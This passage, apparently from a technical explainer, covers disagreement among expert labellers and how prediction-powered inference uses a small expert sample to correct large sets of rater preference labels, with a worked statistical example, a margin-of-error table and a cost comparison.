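The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* agreed even less. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task chose the same level 55.3% of the time. If each had independently chosen the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would have matched 55.7% of the time. So apart from the general preference for the higher level, one lawyer's choice gave almost no information about another's. This is partly because they were usually reading different documents. With rubrics, where two or more lawyers sometimes scored the same document, agreement was moderate, at 0.44 on a similar scale.

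Disagreement between experts doesn't set a firm limit on what a reward model can learn. The study of research reports treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for models trained on its labels. But a model that always predicted the three experts' majority choice would match 86% of their individual votes, because it would match all three votes on unanimous pairs and two of three on the rest.

### Correcting rater labels with a small expert sample

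Expert labels are expensive and rater labels are plentiful, so a developer may want to combine them. Prediction-powered inference does this. It uses a large set of cheap labels and then corrects them with a small set of pairs that have both kinds. Unlike the Dawid-Skene method, it doesn't require raters to make independent mistakes, because the experts supply an outside reference. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate for a feature can be written as

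$$\hat\theta = \bar e + \lambda\,(\bar R - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar e$ is the share of pairs in the small sample for which experts prefer the version with the feature, $\bar r$ is the raters' share on the same pairs, and $\bar R$ is the raters' share on the large set. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the rater labels count. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even if the raters are biased.

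Suppose raters prefer the version with a list in 70% of 2,000 pairs. In a separate set of 200 pairs, raters prefer it in 71% and experts in 54%, and the two groups disagree on 25%. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the corrected estimate is $0.54 + 0.70 - 0.71$, or 53%.

The margin of error has two sources. On the 200 pairs, the difference between an expert's choice and a rater's is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of $0.25 - 0.17^2$, or 0.221. On the 2,000 pairs, the variance of a rater's choice is $0.7 \times 0.3$, or 0.21. The 95% margin is therefore

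$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.221}{200}+\frac{0.21}{2000}} \approx 0.068$$

or 6.8 percentage points. The experts' 200 choices alone would give 54%, with a margin of 6.9 points. The 2,000 rater labels have improved the margin by a tenth of a point.

The rater labels add so little because experts and raters often choose differently on the same pair, and only 200 pairs are available to estimate that difference. More rater labels can't fix this, and even with 20,000 the margin would still be 6.5 points.

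Setting $\lambda$ to its best value here, about 0.51, helps somewhat and gives an estimate of 53.5% with a margin of 6.0 points. The developer would need about 264 expert labels to get that margin without rater labels, so the 2,000 rater labels narrow the margin as much as about 64 more expert labels would.

Rater labels become more useful when they predict the experts' choices pair by pair. The next table keeps the overall rates at 71% and 54% and changes only how often the two groups differ:

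| Pairs on which raters and experts differ | Margin with $\lambda = 1$ | Margin with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (choices unrelated) | 9.6 points | 6.9 points |
| 25% | 6.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 17% (the minimum for these rates) | 5.6 points | 5.2 points |

When the raters' choices are unrelated to the experts', the best $\lambda$ is zero and the method gives the raters' labels no weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that its sample-size formulas reduce to the ordinary ones when the cheap labels carry no information. A very strong bias has the same effect. If raters chose the list in every pair, their labels would never vary and so couldn't help predict when an expert would choose it.

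*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports this difficulty in a study that used language models' preferences as the cheap labels and human preferences as the standard. The two were only weakly correlated, and the version of the method that tunes $\lambda$ improved the estimates only marginally. A new version did better by first identifying the comparisons on which the models tended to agree with people. A developer could likewise look for kinds of question on which raters closely agree with experts, such as simple recipes, and rely on rater labels mainly for those.

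The 200 pairs also have to be a random sample of the pairs the estimate covers. If experts see only the pairs that divided raters, the correction will reflect only those pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume the pairs were not chosen based on earlier votes, and it proposes a variant for cases where they were.

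For a suspected shared bias, the most informative number in the example is the gap between raters and experts, which needs no correction. On the same 200 pairs, raters preferred the list 17 points more often than experts did, give or take about 6.5 points. This gap is enough to show that experts don't share much of the raters' preference. It doesn't show whether the experts' own 54% reflects a real benefit, because the corrected estimate keeps any bias that experts have, such as a liking for long documents.

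Cost may decide whether the method is worth using. At a dollar each, 2,000 new rater labels would cost $2,000, while the 64 expert labels they replace would cost about $260 at the rate for Snorkel's lawyers or about $2,050 at the rate for law-firm lawyers. A developer who already has the rater labels from training loses nothing by using them, but one starting from scratch would often do better to pay for more expert judgments.
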